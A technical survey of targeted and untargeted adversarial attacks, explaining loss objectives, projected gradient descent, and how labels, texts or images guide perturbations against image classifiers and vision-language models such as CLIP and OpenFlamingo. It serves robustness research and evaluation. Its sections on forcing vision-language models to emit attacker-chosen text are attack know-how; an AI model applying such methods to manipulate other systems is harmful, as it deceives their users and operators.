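# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks, and the labels, texts and images that guide them

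## What separates a targeted attack from an untargeted one?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Most of the research concerns images, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an early demonstration in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered a picture of a vehicle so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a neural network labelled it an ostrich.

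An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong output that the attacker chose beforehand.

Papernot and colleagues point out that if a slight alteration makes a driverless car misclassify a stop sign, the car does not stop. It hardly matters what the car classifies the sign as, so an untargeted attack is enough to cause harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face-recognition systems. A wearer who wants to enter a building as somebody else needs a targeted attack, because the system has to return that one person's name. If the wearer only wants to go unrecognised, the same kind of frames can be used for an untargeted attack, which is easier.

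### The parts of an attack

The source image x is the clean picture, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to get x′ = x + δ. Without a limit on δ, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget ε, the largest amount by which any one pixel may change. Brightness commonly runs from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 16/255, a pixel of brightness 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. All pixels can change by the full budget at once.

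In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that a per-pixel limit stops making sense at half the brightness range, because an attacker can then turn any image plain grey and no model can do better than guess. They also concede that a per-pixel limit is a poor match for real attackers. Someone writing malware, for instance, cares only that the altered program still runs. They defend the limit on the grounds that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

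The attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can do this. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the gradients, and may only be able to upload a photograph to a website and read the label that comes back. Some services return a probability for every class, others only the top label, and many limit the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters.

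A black-box attacker can still compute a perturbation on a model they can access, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the model under attack, called the victim. When an adversarial example computed on the surrogate succeeds on the victim, this is called transfer. For example, an attacker might train a classifier on photographs similar to the victim's training data, compute the perturbation on that classifier, and submit the perturbed photograph to the website that uses the victim.

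Many attacks manipulate a model's internal description of an image rather than its final label. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a text into a vector, called its embedding. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives an example from the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot. A deep network encoded each camera image, and a simpler classifier sorted the embeddings into 28 household objects. The attack perturbed pictures towards chosen wrong classes, and in one case the classifier labelled a laundry detergent as a cup. At larger perturbations, the embeddings of the altered pictures became indistinguishable from those of the chosen class, although the pictures still looked nothing like it. CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders, is trained to give matching images and captions similar embeddings in a shared space, so an attacker can also measure how close an image is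 to a sentence.

Attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that meet the attack's success criterion. Suppose an attacker perturbs 200 photographs, aiming each at the label "cup". The classifier gets 120 of them wrong, including 50 that it labels as cups. The targeted success rate is 25%, and the untargeted success rate is 60%. Papers have to specify how they count the 70 images that were misclassified as something other than a cup. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) describes an image aimed at one class but classified as another wrong class as a "semi-successful" targeted attack, and does not count it as a success.

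A success rate also means little without the perturbation budget. With an unlimited budget every attack should reach 100%, so Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the perturbation in that case. Images the model already gets wrong can also inflate the success rate. If a classifier is right on 80% of images, an untargeted attack "succeeds" on the other 20% without changing them. Some papers exclude those images, and others count any change from the model's original answer as a success, whether or not that answer was right.

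### Two objectives

Both kinds of attack optimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits a given label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to label y for image x. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on correct labels, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image.

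An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true label:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

A targeted attack picks a label t different from y and lowers the loss on it:

minimise L(x + δ, t), with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

The untargeted objective needs only the true label, while the targeted one needs a label the attacker chooses. That label, or a text or image that serves the same purpose, is the attack's guidance.

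An attack can improve either objective without succeeding. For example, a classifier might give a photograph 0.90 for "mug", 0.06 for "bowl" and 0.04 for "vase", and an untargeted attack might change these scores to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The loss on "mug" rises from 0.1 to 0.8, but the label is still "mug". Biggio and Roli use objectives more closely tied to whether the attack succeeds. For an untargeted attack, they maximise the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class, which is positive exactly when the classifier errs. For a targeted attack, they maximise the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the others.

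The standard way to solve these problems is projected gradient descent, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the reference method. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, moves every pixel by a small fixed step α in that direction, and then projects the result by moving any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Each step is xₖ₊₁ = Π[xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y))], where Π is the projection and k counts the steps. For a targeted attack, y becomes t and the plus sign becomes a minus. With a budget of 16/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel can reach its limit in eight steps, and later steps can still move it back if the gradient changes direction. The fast gradient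 sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. The search can get stuck on a perturbation that is better than its neighbours but not the best within the budget, so researchers often restart it from random points. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of several images. The runs ended at very different perturbations with very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks of this sort generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps at a budget of 8/255.

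### How the goals nest

Carlini and colleagues write the two criteria as sets of images. An untargeted attack looks for an x′ in the set where f(x′) ≠ y, where f(x′) is the classifier's label for x′. A targeted attack looks for one in the set where f(x′) = t. As long as t is not y, every targeted success is also an untargeted success. The reverse is not always true when there are three or more classes. For example, an attack meant to change the mug's label to "bowl" might change it to "vase" instead, which is an error but not the target label.

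An untargeted attack succeeds with any input that would make a targeted attack succeed for at least one wrong class. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack there can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack needs a specific one. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treat an untargeted attack as a shortcut for running a targeted attack on each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. They describe the shortcut as more efficient but often less accurate. In principle, the untargeted goal is never harder than the targeted one, though an actual search may miss solutions that exist.

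With only two classes, there is only one wrong class, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. For example, if a malware detector labels every file either "malicious" or "benign", the only way to make it mislabel a malicious file is to make it label the file "benign". This is usually what attackers want, and few would bother to make a harmless file look malicious.

Some goals fall between untargeted and targeted, as when an attacker may accept any class from a set T. Someone hiding a weapon from a scanner, for example, might accept having it classified as any of several harmless objects, but not as a different weapon. The attack is untargeted if T contains every class except y, and targeted if T contains only one class. Another common goal is the least likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability on the source image. This is a targeted attack in which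 a rule picks t, which prevents easy successes such as changing one breed of dog to another.

| Goal | The attack succeeds if | What the attack does to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | f(x′) ≠ y | raises the loss on y |
| Any class from a set T | f(x′) is in T | lowers the loss on whichever class in T is easiest to reach |
| Least likely class | f(x′) = t, where t had the lowest probability on x | lowers the loss on t |
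| Chosen class | f(x′) = t, where the attacker picks t | lowers the loss on t |

A "targeted success rate" therefore depends on who picked t and how. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. They find the easiest and hardest by attacking every wrong class, or 100 randomly chosen ones on ImageNet. The easiest-class figure is in effect an untargeted result, because the attacker chooses t after seeing which class was easiest to reach.

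Papernot and colleagues add goals at both ends of the range. Their weakest goal is confidence reduction, which lowers the model's confidence in its label without changing the label. Their strongest is source/target misclassification, which makes the model assign a specific input to a specific class. Most later papers call this a targeted attack. Papernot and colleagues use "targeted misclassification" for producing any input that the model puts in the chosen class, such as a noise pattern that a network classifies as a television with high confidence. Such a pattern has no source image and no correct label, so it is not an adversarial example in the sense used above.

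### When the answer is text

A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a text prompt, and answers in text. Attacks on it can still be untargeted or targeted, but the tests f(x′) ≠ y and f(x′) = t no longer work. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, "a puppy playing in the sand" and "a dog by the sea" are both correct answers. Comparing exact strings would count a harmless paraphrase as a successful untargeted attack, and would count a targeted attack as a failure if the answer conveyed the attacker's message in other words.

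Exact comparison works when a task has essentially one right answer. Vassilev and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner could make a speech-to-text model transcribe a recording as any sentence they chose, by altering the recording in ways that left it sounding almost the same. When a model describes an image freely, somebody has to judge what the description means. An untargeted attack succeeds if the description is no longer true of the source image, and a targeted attack if it conveys the chosen content.

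The judge can be a person, another language model, a keyword search, or an embedding similarity score with a cut-off. All of them make mistakes. A keyword search for "cat" accepts "there is no cat in this picture", and a success rate based on similarity depends on the cut-off. The chosen content also has to be false of the source image. An attack meant to make the dog photograph yield "an animal outdoors" would succeed without changing the image, as would a classifier attack with t = y.

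It also becomes less certain that every targeted success is an untargeted one. Suppose the attacker alters a photograph of a dog to make the model report a red bus, and the model answers "a dog sitting beside a red bus". A judge who looks for the bus records a targeted success. The answer is also an untargeted success if one false statement makes it wrong, but not if it must omit the dog to count as wrong. A paper that uses the second rule for its untargeted attacks can therefore report a targeted success that isn't an untargeted one.

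The attacker can still optimise a loss. A vision-language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability given the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. For a chosen sentence with tokens t₁ to tₘ, the loss is the sum of −log p(tᵢ | x′, prompt, earlier tokens), which projected gradient descent can lower as before. It measures only the probability of that exact sentence, but the attack succeeds if the answer has the right meaning in any wording. The loss also covers only one prompt, and an image that works for "describe this picture" may not work for "how many people are there?"

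Both goals differ from that of a jailbreak, which Vassilev and colleagues define as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs." A jailbreak succeeds when the model produces forbidden content, in whatever words, even if that content is not a wrong answer.

### Older meanings of "targeted"

In computer security, "targeted" first described which inputs the attacker cared about. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks on learning systems by the attacker's influence over training, the kind of damage, and specificity, which ranged from "targeted" to "indiscriminate". The most targeted attacks concern one input or a few, while in the most indiscriminate, any input of a broad class will do. For example, a targeted attacker might need to get a particular piece of malicious traffic past a detector. The paper's running example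 was a network intrusion detector with two outputs, normal and intrusion. Each input had only one possible wrong answer, so the attacker could not choose which error to cause.

Image classifiers with many classes created that choice, and researchers reused the old word for it. Papernot and colleagues applied "targeted" to the output in 2015. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, objected that this invited confusion with the 2006 sense. They kept "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for inputs and added a separate property, error specificity. An attack is error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong class and error-generic if any wrong class will do. Their paper is about poisoning, which means tampering with training data, but they say the added property also applies to attacks on finished models.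 Biggio and Roli, both co-authors of that paper, use the new terms for adversarial examples in their survey. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, kept the old sense, defining targeted attacks as those that affect particular instances.

The two properties are independent. Someone who wants one employee's photograph to be identified as anyone else is running a targeted attack in the 2006 sense but an untargeted one in today's. Someone who wants every visitor to be identified as the company's director is running an untargeted attack in the 2006 sense but a targeted one in today's.

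"Targeted" became the standard term, although "error-specific" is clearer. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as a common vocabulary, defines an attack as targeted if "the adversarial example's class is selected by the attacker" and untargeted if the examples are "misclassified to any other incorrect class". The taxonomy is not wholly consistent, since its general description of attacks on finished models refers to changing the classification to a class "of the attacker's choice", which, read literally, excludes untargeted attacks. Its glossary also keeps the 2006 meaning of "targeted" in "targeted poisoning attack", which is an attack that changes the prediction on a small number of chosen samples. Like much of the literature, it calls the victim the "target model" even when the attack is untargeted.

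## What information does each attack need?

An attack's objective must specify which way to push the model's output, and five kinds of guidance can do this. In the table below, E(x) is the embedding of an image x, G(c) is the embedding of a text c, and d is the distance between two embeddings. This distance is often one minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. L is the loss on a label or sentence, as before, and the perturbation budget applies in every row.

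| Guidance | Objective | Where it comes from | What it costs to obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label y, or the model's own prediction | maximise L(x + δ, y) | a labelled dataset, a person, or a classifier run on x | nothing if the dataset has labels; otherwise a glance or one run per image |
| Target class label t | minimise L(x + δ, t) | the model's list of classes | nothing, if the list contains what the attacker wants |
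| Target text c | minimise d(E(x + δ), G(c)), or L(x + δ, c) | the attacker writes it | a sentence |
| Target image xₜ | minimise d(E(x + δ), E(xₜ)) | a photo collection, an image generator, or an edited copy of x | a search, or one or more runs of a generator |
| Source image alone | maximise d(E(x + δ), E(x)) | the attacker already has it | nothing |

### Finding a true label

Most researchers run untargeted attacks on datasets that come with labels. Someone with an unlabelled photograph can label it by eye, or run a classifier and use its prediction as y. But if the classifier labels a wolf "dog", an attack that pushes the prediction away from "dog" may change it to the correct label, "wolf".

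*Headless Horseman* (2020) attacks a victim model when the attacker knows only which encoder it uses, not its classes. The attacker runs the image through an ImageNet classifier, picks a class by its rank in the output, and pushes the image towards that class. The image doesn't have to belong to any ImageNet class. The attack is targeted for the ImageNet classifier but untargeted for the victim.

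An attacker can know the true label without having access to the model's parameters. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives the usual untargeted objective for a black-box attacker who sees only the victim model's top label.

When the model answers in text, a correct caption can take the place of y. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked OpenFlamingo, an open-source vision-language model, by raising the loss on a caption from the dataset. In VizWiz, a question-answering dataset with ten human answers per image, one answer is often "unanswerable" while others are accurate. Schlarmann and Hein avoided using "unanswerable" as the correct text unless more than half of the answers were of that kind, because pushing the model away from it might have pushed the model towards a correct answer.

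Zheng, Jiang and Deng (2024), in *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training*, show how much the true label can help an attack. They used CLIP as a classifier by comparing each image with sentences such as "A photo of a dog". CLIP classified 62.3% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. An attack guided only by the source image cut this to 15.3%, and one that pushed the image away from the sentence for its true class cut it to 0.004%. Both attacks used a perturbation budget of 2/255 and ten steps.

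They also tested guidance of intermediate quality on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, where CLIP had to pick a correct caption for each image. CLIP's first choice was right for 81.5% of unaltered images, and for 25.6% after an attack guided by the source image alone. A second attack pushed each image away from the five sentences that CLIP matched to it most closely, out of 1,000 built on ImageNet class names, and accuracy fell to 11.5%. When the photographs' real captions guided the attack, accuracy fell to zero. The real captions had an advantage, because CLIP was choosing among the same captions that guided the attack. These were also white-box attacks, so the gap could be smaller on a model whose internals the attacker cannot access.

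Zheng and colleagues' loss also pulls the image towards the nearest wrong sentence. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) similarly pushes images away from matching texts and towards mismatched ones. Both attacks are still untargeted, because the attacker doesn't care which wrong sentence the image ends up near.

### Choosing a target

Picking a target label takes no work, but to find the easiest and hardest targets, Carlini and Wagner had to run an attack for every class they considered. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) instead uses language models to find the classes most and least related to the true one, and treats them as the attacker's best and worst cases.

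Target images take more work to prepare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to turn a target text into a picture. The attack needs only the finished picture, not the generator's gradients, so a commercial image service would also work. Computing the perturbation took about 0.59 seconds per image on one CLIP encoder, whether the target was a text or an image. A single picture fixes details the attacker may not care about, such as the angle from which a bus appears. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) therefore generates a set of pictures from the target text and uses a weighted mixture of those that match the text best.

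An attack can take a lot of computation even when the information that guides it is easy to get. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein's untargeted attack needed only ten steps to make OpenFlamingo's captions much worse. Their targeted attack made the model produce a chosen sentence for 0% of 100 images after ten steps, 12% after 100 steps and 83% after 5,000 steps.

### Why class labels were not enough

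Labels are convenient when a model has a fixed list of classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes has one output for each, so the attacker picks a class, and the loss depends directly on that class's output.

Captions don't fit this scheme, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues explained in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017). If every caption were a class, each paraphrase would need its own class, and there could be more classes than training images. They instead guided the attack with either a complete target caption or a few keywords around which the captioning model could build its own sentence.

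A class list also leaves out most of what an attacker might want a model to output. For example, Zhao and colleagues used "A robot is playing in the field" as one target text, and ImageNet has no class for it. CLIP's encoders can embed any sentence or picture, so either can serve as a target. Zhao and colleagues tried images as well as texts because earlier research suggested that vision-language models may treat a sentence as little more than a bag of words, which would make the match between a text and an image an unreliable objective.

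Open-ended questions can also be about the rest of the picture. In an example from *Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a picture shows books, pencils, alphabet blocks and an apple, and the attacker wants the model to identify the apple as a baseball. The target text "a baseball" doesn't describe the other objects, and a model attacked with it gives unnatural answers when someone asks what is below the baseball. Jang and colleagues instead make a target image by editing the original. One model locates the apple and another replaces it with a baseball, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

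### Three ways to write a targeted attack

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, compare three formulations of a targeted attack. Here fₛ is the surrogate model, and L measures the mismatch between its output and the target:

1. Target label: minimise L(fₛ(x + δ), yₜ), where yₜ differs from the true label y.
2. Target image: minimise L(fₛ(x + δ), fₛ(xₜ)), where xₜ differs from x.
3. AnyAttack: minimise L(fₛ(xᵣ + δ), fₛ(x)), where xᵣ is a random image unrelated to x.

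In the first two formulas, x is the source image, to which the noise is added, but in the third, AnyAttack's, x is the target image and the noise is added to xᵣ. If x shows a red bus and xᵣ shows a dog, the attack adds noise to the dog picture until the surrogate gives it an embedding similar to the bus picture's. When Zhang and colleagues write that the "original image" serves as supervision, they mean the bus picture.

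The third formula is the same as the second with the letters renamed, but the attacks find δ differently. An ordinary target-image attack optimises the noise for one pair of images and starts again for the next pair. AnyAttack trains a network that takes the embedding of x and outputs the noise. The network never receives xᵣ, so it has to learn noise that works on any picture it is added to. After training, it can produce noise for a new target without optimising again.

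Zhang and colleagues chose this design because target labels limit how far such training can scale. They consider it impractical to expect a generator trained on ImageNet to work well against vision-language models. Their formula accepts any image as x, so they could train on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, without using the captions.

### What "supervision" can mean

Zhang and colleagues call their formulation "unsupervised", which is easy to misread as "untargeted". "Supervision" can refer to what defines the attack's goal, what data the attack is trained on, or what the user must supply for each attack.

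AnyAttack is targeted because the user chooses a target image for each attack, and the content of that image defines the goal. The user also chooses the image that will carry the noise. Training uses unlabelled images, though the CLIP encoder that guides it was trained on captioned images.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, train a separate generator for each target class, such as "fire truck". Each generator learns to give 50,000 assorted images features like those of 1,300 pictures of the target class. After training, the user supplies only a source image, but a new target requires a new set of pictures and another round of training. The paper describes the method as independent of labels, which is true of its loss, but collecting 1,300 pictures of fire trucks amounts to labelling them.

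Training can also use a different kind of guidance from what the user supplies. In *DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the user types an instruction, a language model turns it into a code, and a generator produces the perturbation from that code. For attacks on CLIP-like models, however, the training loss compares the perturbed image with a target image if the attack is targeted, and with the clean image if it is untargeted.

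Some attacks are computed without any data. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) computes one perturbation meant to work on any image, by making it activate every layer of the network as strongly as possible. The attacker needs the network but no images until applying the perturbation. Doing without data is a stricter condition than doing without labels, and *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) distinguishes the two in its overview of universal perturbations, where the label-free methods still rely on images. Projected gradient descent on a single image has no training stage, so the question of training data doesn't arise.

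### Targets and labels are separate choices

The term "self-supervised" doesn't show whether an attack has a target either. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) uses it for an untargeted attack that pushes an image's internal features away from their original values, and calls attacks based on cross-entropy "supervised". Zhang and colleagues use "self-supervised" for a targeted attack.

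Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, write out projected gradient descent for all four combinations:

| | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | move away from the true label: maximise L(x + δ, y) | move away from the source image's embedding: maximise d(E(x + δ), E(x)) |
| Targeted | move towards a chosen label: minimise L(x + δ, t) | move towards a target image's embedding: minimise d(E(x + δ), E(xₜ)) |

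AnyAttack belongs in the bottom right cell. Target texts are harder to place. They count as labels if "label" covers any description, which is how Zhang and colleagues use the word.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska illustrate the bottom right cell with an attacker who has a public encoder but no access to the private classifier built on it. The attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat until its embedding resembles that of a dog photograph, and the classifier then labels the cat as a dog. The attacker chooses the outcome by choosing the dog photograph, so the attack needs no label.

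Without labels, there is no predicted class to check, so it is less clear what counts as success. For untargeted attacks, Petrov and Kwiatkowska propose comparing how far the embedding moved with the distances between random pairs of images. For targeted attacks, they divide the distance to the target after the attack by the distance before it. A ratio of 0.1 means the attack closed 90% of the gap, but whether that is enough to fool a particular classifier depends on its decision boundaries.

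## How does a class label guide an attack, and how much harder is a chosen class?

With white-box access to an image classifier, an attacker can compute how a change to any pixel affects the score of every class. A label is then enough to guide the attack, given a loss that turns the label into a direction for changing the pixels. Researchers have tried many such losses since 2013, and the choice of loss affects how hard it seems to reach a chosen class.

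### From label to loss

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began with targeted attacks. They set no perturbation budget and looked for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen label t:

minimise ‖δ‖² such that f(x + δ) = t.

Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This problem is hard to solve directly, because the label stays the same until it suddenly flips, so there is no slope to follow. They solved an easier one instead:

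minimise c · ‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, t).

The constant c sets how much keeping the perturbation small matters compared with reaching the chosen class t. Repeating the search with different values of c identified the smallest perturbation that worked.

These searches were slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced them with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, δ = ε · sign(∇L(x, y)), which uses the true label and is untargeted. They reasoned from linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of n input values. If the weights have an average size of m, moving every value by ε in the direction that helps the attack changes the score by ε · m · n. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so with an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 to each value, the score moves by about 27. On MNIST, a collection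 of handwritten digits, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which the attack raised to 99% with changes of a quarter of the brightness range.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced an attack that targets the least likely class by lowering the loss on that class in many small steps. The goal was to produce more striking errors, such as a dog classified as an airplane.

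In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that aiming at the least likely class caused more errors than an untargeted attack, even though that class should be hard to reach. Their classifier got 78.3% of unaltered images right. At a budget of 16/255, its accuracy fell to 25.9% under the iterative untargeted attack and to 0.7% under the least-likely-class attack, with any wrong label counted as an error in both cases. The untargeted goal is never the harder one, so the search guided by the true label must have missed errors it could have caused.

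Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses for targeted attacks and preferred one built on the classifier's raw scores. These scores, called logits, are the numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Like Biggio and Roli's targeted objective, it compares the chosen class with its strongest rival. If zᵢ is the raw score of class i, this margin loss is

f(x′) = max(highest zᵢ among the classes other than t − zₜ, 0).

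The loss f is zero once the target class t has the top score. The attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), so once it reaches the target, it only has to shrink the perturbation δ. On MNIST, with a randomly chosen target, this loss gave an average perturbation length of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy, and both succeeded on every image. Three of the other losses, all computed from probabilities, reached the hardest class on only 17% to 24% of images in the same setting. Losses based on raw scores also matter for transfer.

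Cross-entropy has a particular weakness in untargeted attacks, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace to its gradient:

∇L(x, y) = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i.

If the model is almost certain of the true label, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0. Every term in the gradient is then tiny, and the computer may round them all to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to move in. One classifier, trained on small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection, got 81.3% of unaltered images right and still got 79.7% right under an untargeted cross-entropy attack. A combination of four attacks cut this to 40.2%. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its labels, made a cross-entropy attack far more effective.

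A loss on a chosen label t keeps its gradient even when the model is certain of y. Replacing y with t in the formula leaves roughly ∇z_y − ∇zₜ, which is not small. Rounding can spoil a targeted attack too, if the software uses probabilities already rounded to zero. This happened with defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network to be extremely confident. Carlini and Wagner found that distillation made raw scores roughly 80 times larger and stopped earlier attacks, but their own attacks still succeeded on every image.

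### Label leaking

Using the true label can also make a model look more robust than it is. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on images perturbed with the fast gradient sign method, then tested it on images perturbed in the same way. At a budget of 8/255, it classified 88.7% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 76.6% of unaltered images.

Kurakin and colleagues argue that a one-step attack makes a simple, predictable change that depends on the true label, so a classifier that sees many such changes in training learns to recognise the label from the perturbation. They call this label leaking. When they trained and tested with one-step attacks aimed at the least likely class, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 73.4%, as expected from an attack. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. The effect had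 gone unnoticed on MNIST, where an earlier classifier leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000.

The usual remedy is to replace the true label with the model's own prediction. This leaves the perturbation unchanged when the prediction is right and stops it from revealing the true label when the prediction is wrong. Another option is to target a class chosen without using the true label.

The predicted label works less well for generating training images. A classifier trained on such images correctly classified 40.9% of images under the fast gradient sign method at 8/255, compared with 37.9% for a classifier that had never seen adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the least likely class or a random one for training.

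### A linear example

A small linear classifier shows why one class can cost more to reach than another. It takes two numbers as input and has three classes. For a certain input, class A has the highest score, leading B by 1 and C by 4. Changing the two numbers by δ₁ and δ₂ changes the differences between the scores as follows:

B − A = −1 + δ₁ − δ₂

C − A = −4 + δ₁ + δ₂

Suppose each number may change by at most ε. The best change for reaching B is to raise the first number by ε and lower the second by ε. This narrows A's lead over B by 2ε, so B ties with A at ε = 0.5. The best change for reaching C is to raise both numbers by ε. This also narrows A's lead by 2ε, but A leads C by 4, so a tie needs ε = 2. The required ε is A's lead divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences, which is 1/2 for B and 4/2 for C.

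An untargeted attack can use whichever wrong class needs the smaller perturbation, which here has size 0.5. Making the classifier output C takes a perturbation four times as large. If perturbations are limited to size 1, the untargeted attack succeeds, but the attack aimed at C fails however good the search is.

A class can be hard to reach even when its score is close behind. If C trailed A by 1 but had weight differences of 0.25 and 0.25, the attack would still need a budget of 2, because changing the input would barely narrow the gap.

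A class must beat every other class to become the answer, so beating A may not be enough. In the example it is enough, because when both numbers rise by 2, C draws level with A and B is still 1 behind. But if a fourth class, D, trails A by 2 and has the same weight differences as C, whatever raises C raises D by the same amount. D then always stays 2 ahead of C, and no budget will make the classifier answer C. If D instead trails A by 3 and has weight differences of 1 and 0.8, C can win, but only with a budget above 5. At a budget of 2, D would already have overtaken A, which an untargeted attack would count as a success.

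Goodfellow and colleagues started from random noise and took one gradient step towards each CIFAR-10 class. The step always worked for frogs and trucks, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. They warned that the success rate might fall on datasets with more classes, because a step towards one class can also raise the score of another. Some noise images fooled the network without any step. It classified about half of these as frogs and none as airplanes. The inputs were noise rather than altered photographs, but the results match the linear example in that untargeted errors tend to fall into the easy classes.

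### The easiest, average and hardest classes

Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on trained networks. They built three attacks, each minimising a different measure of change: the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the number of pixels changed. All three reached the easiest, a random and the hardest target class on 100% of the images, so the targets can be compared only by how much each attack had to change the image.

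| Measure of change | Dataset | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change to a pixel, as a share of the brightness range | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |
| Euclidean length | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
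| | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| Pixels changed | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |

The added difficulty of targeting a chosen class depends heavily on how the change to the image is measured. On ImageNet, the hardest target class needed 2.5 times the per-pixel change of the easiest, but over 100 times as many changed pixels. An attack that may alter every pixel can spread the extra change over the whole image, while one that alters as few pixels as possible has to change many more of them.

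Some of the ratios are rough. The ImageNet extremes come from a sample of 100 classes, so the true extremes are probably further apart. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 classifier was wrong on about 20% of unaltered images. For those images, the easiest wrong class required no change, which lowers the average for that column. They avoided this on ImageNet by using only images that the classifier got right.

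The per-pixel changes on ImageNet are tiny. One brightness level out of 255 is about 0.004, so reaching the easiest class required a change of one level on average, and reaching the hardest required about two and a half. Carlini and Wagner write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to reach any desired label, but this claim fits their figure for the easiest class better than their other two figures.

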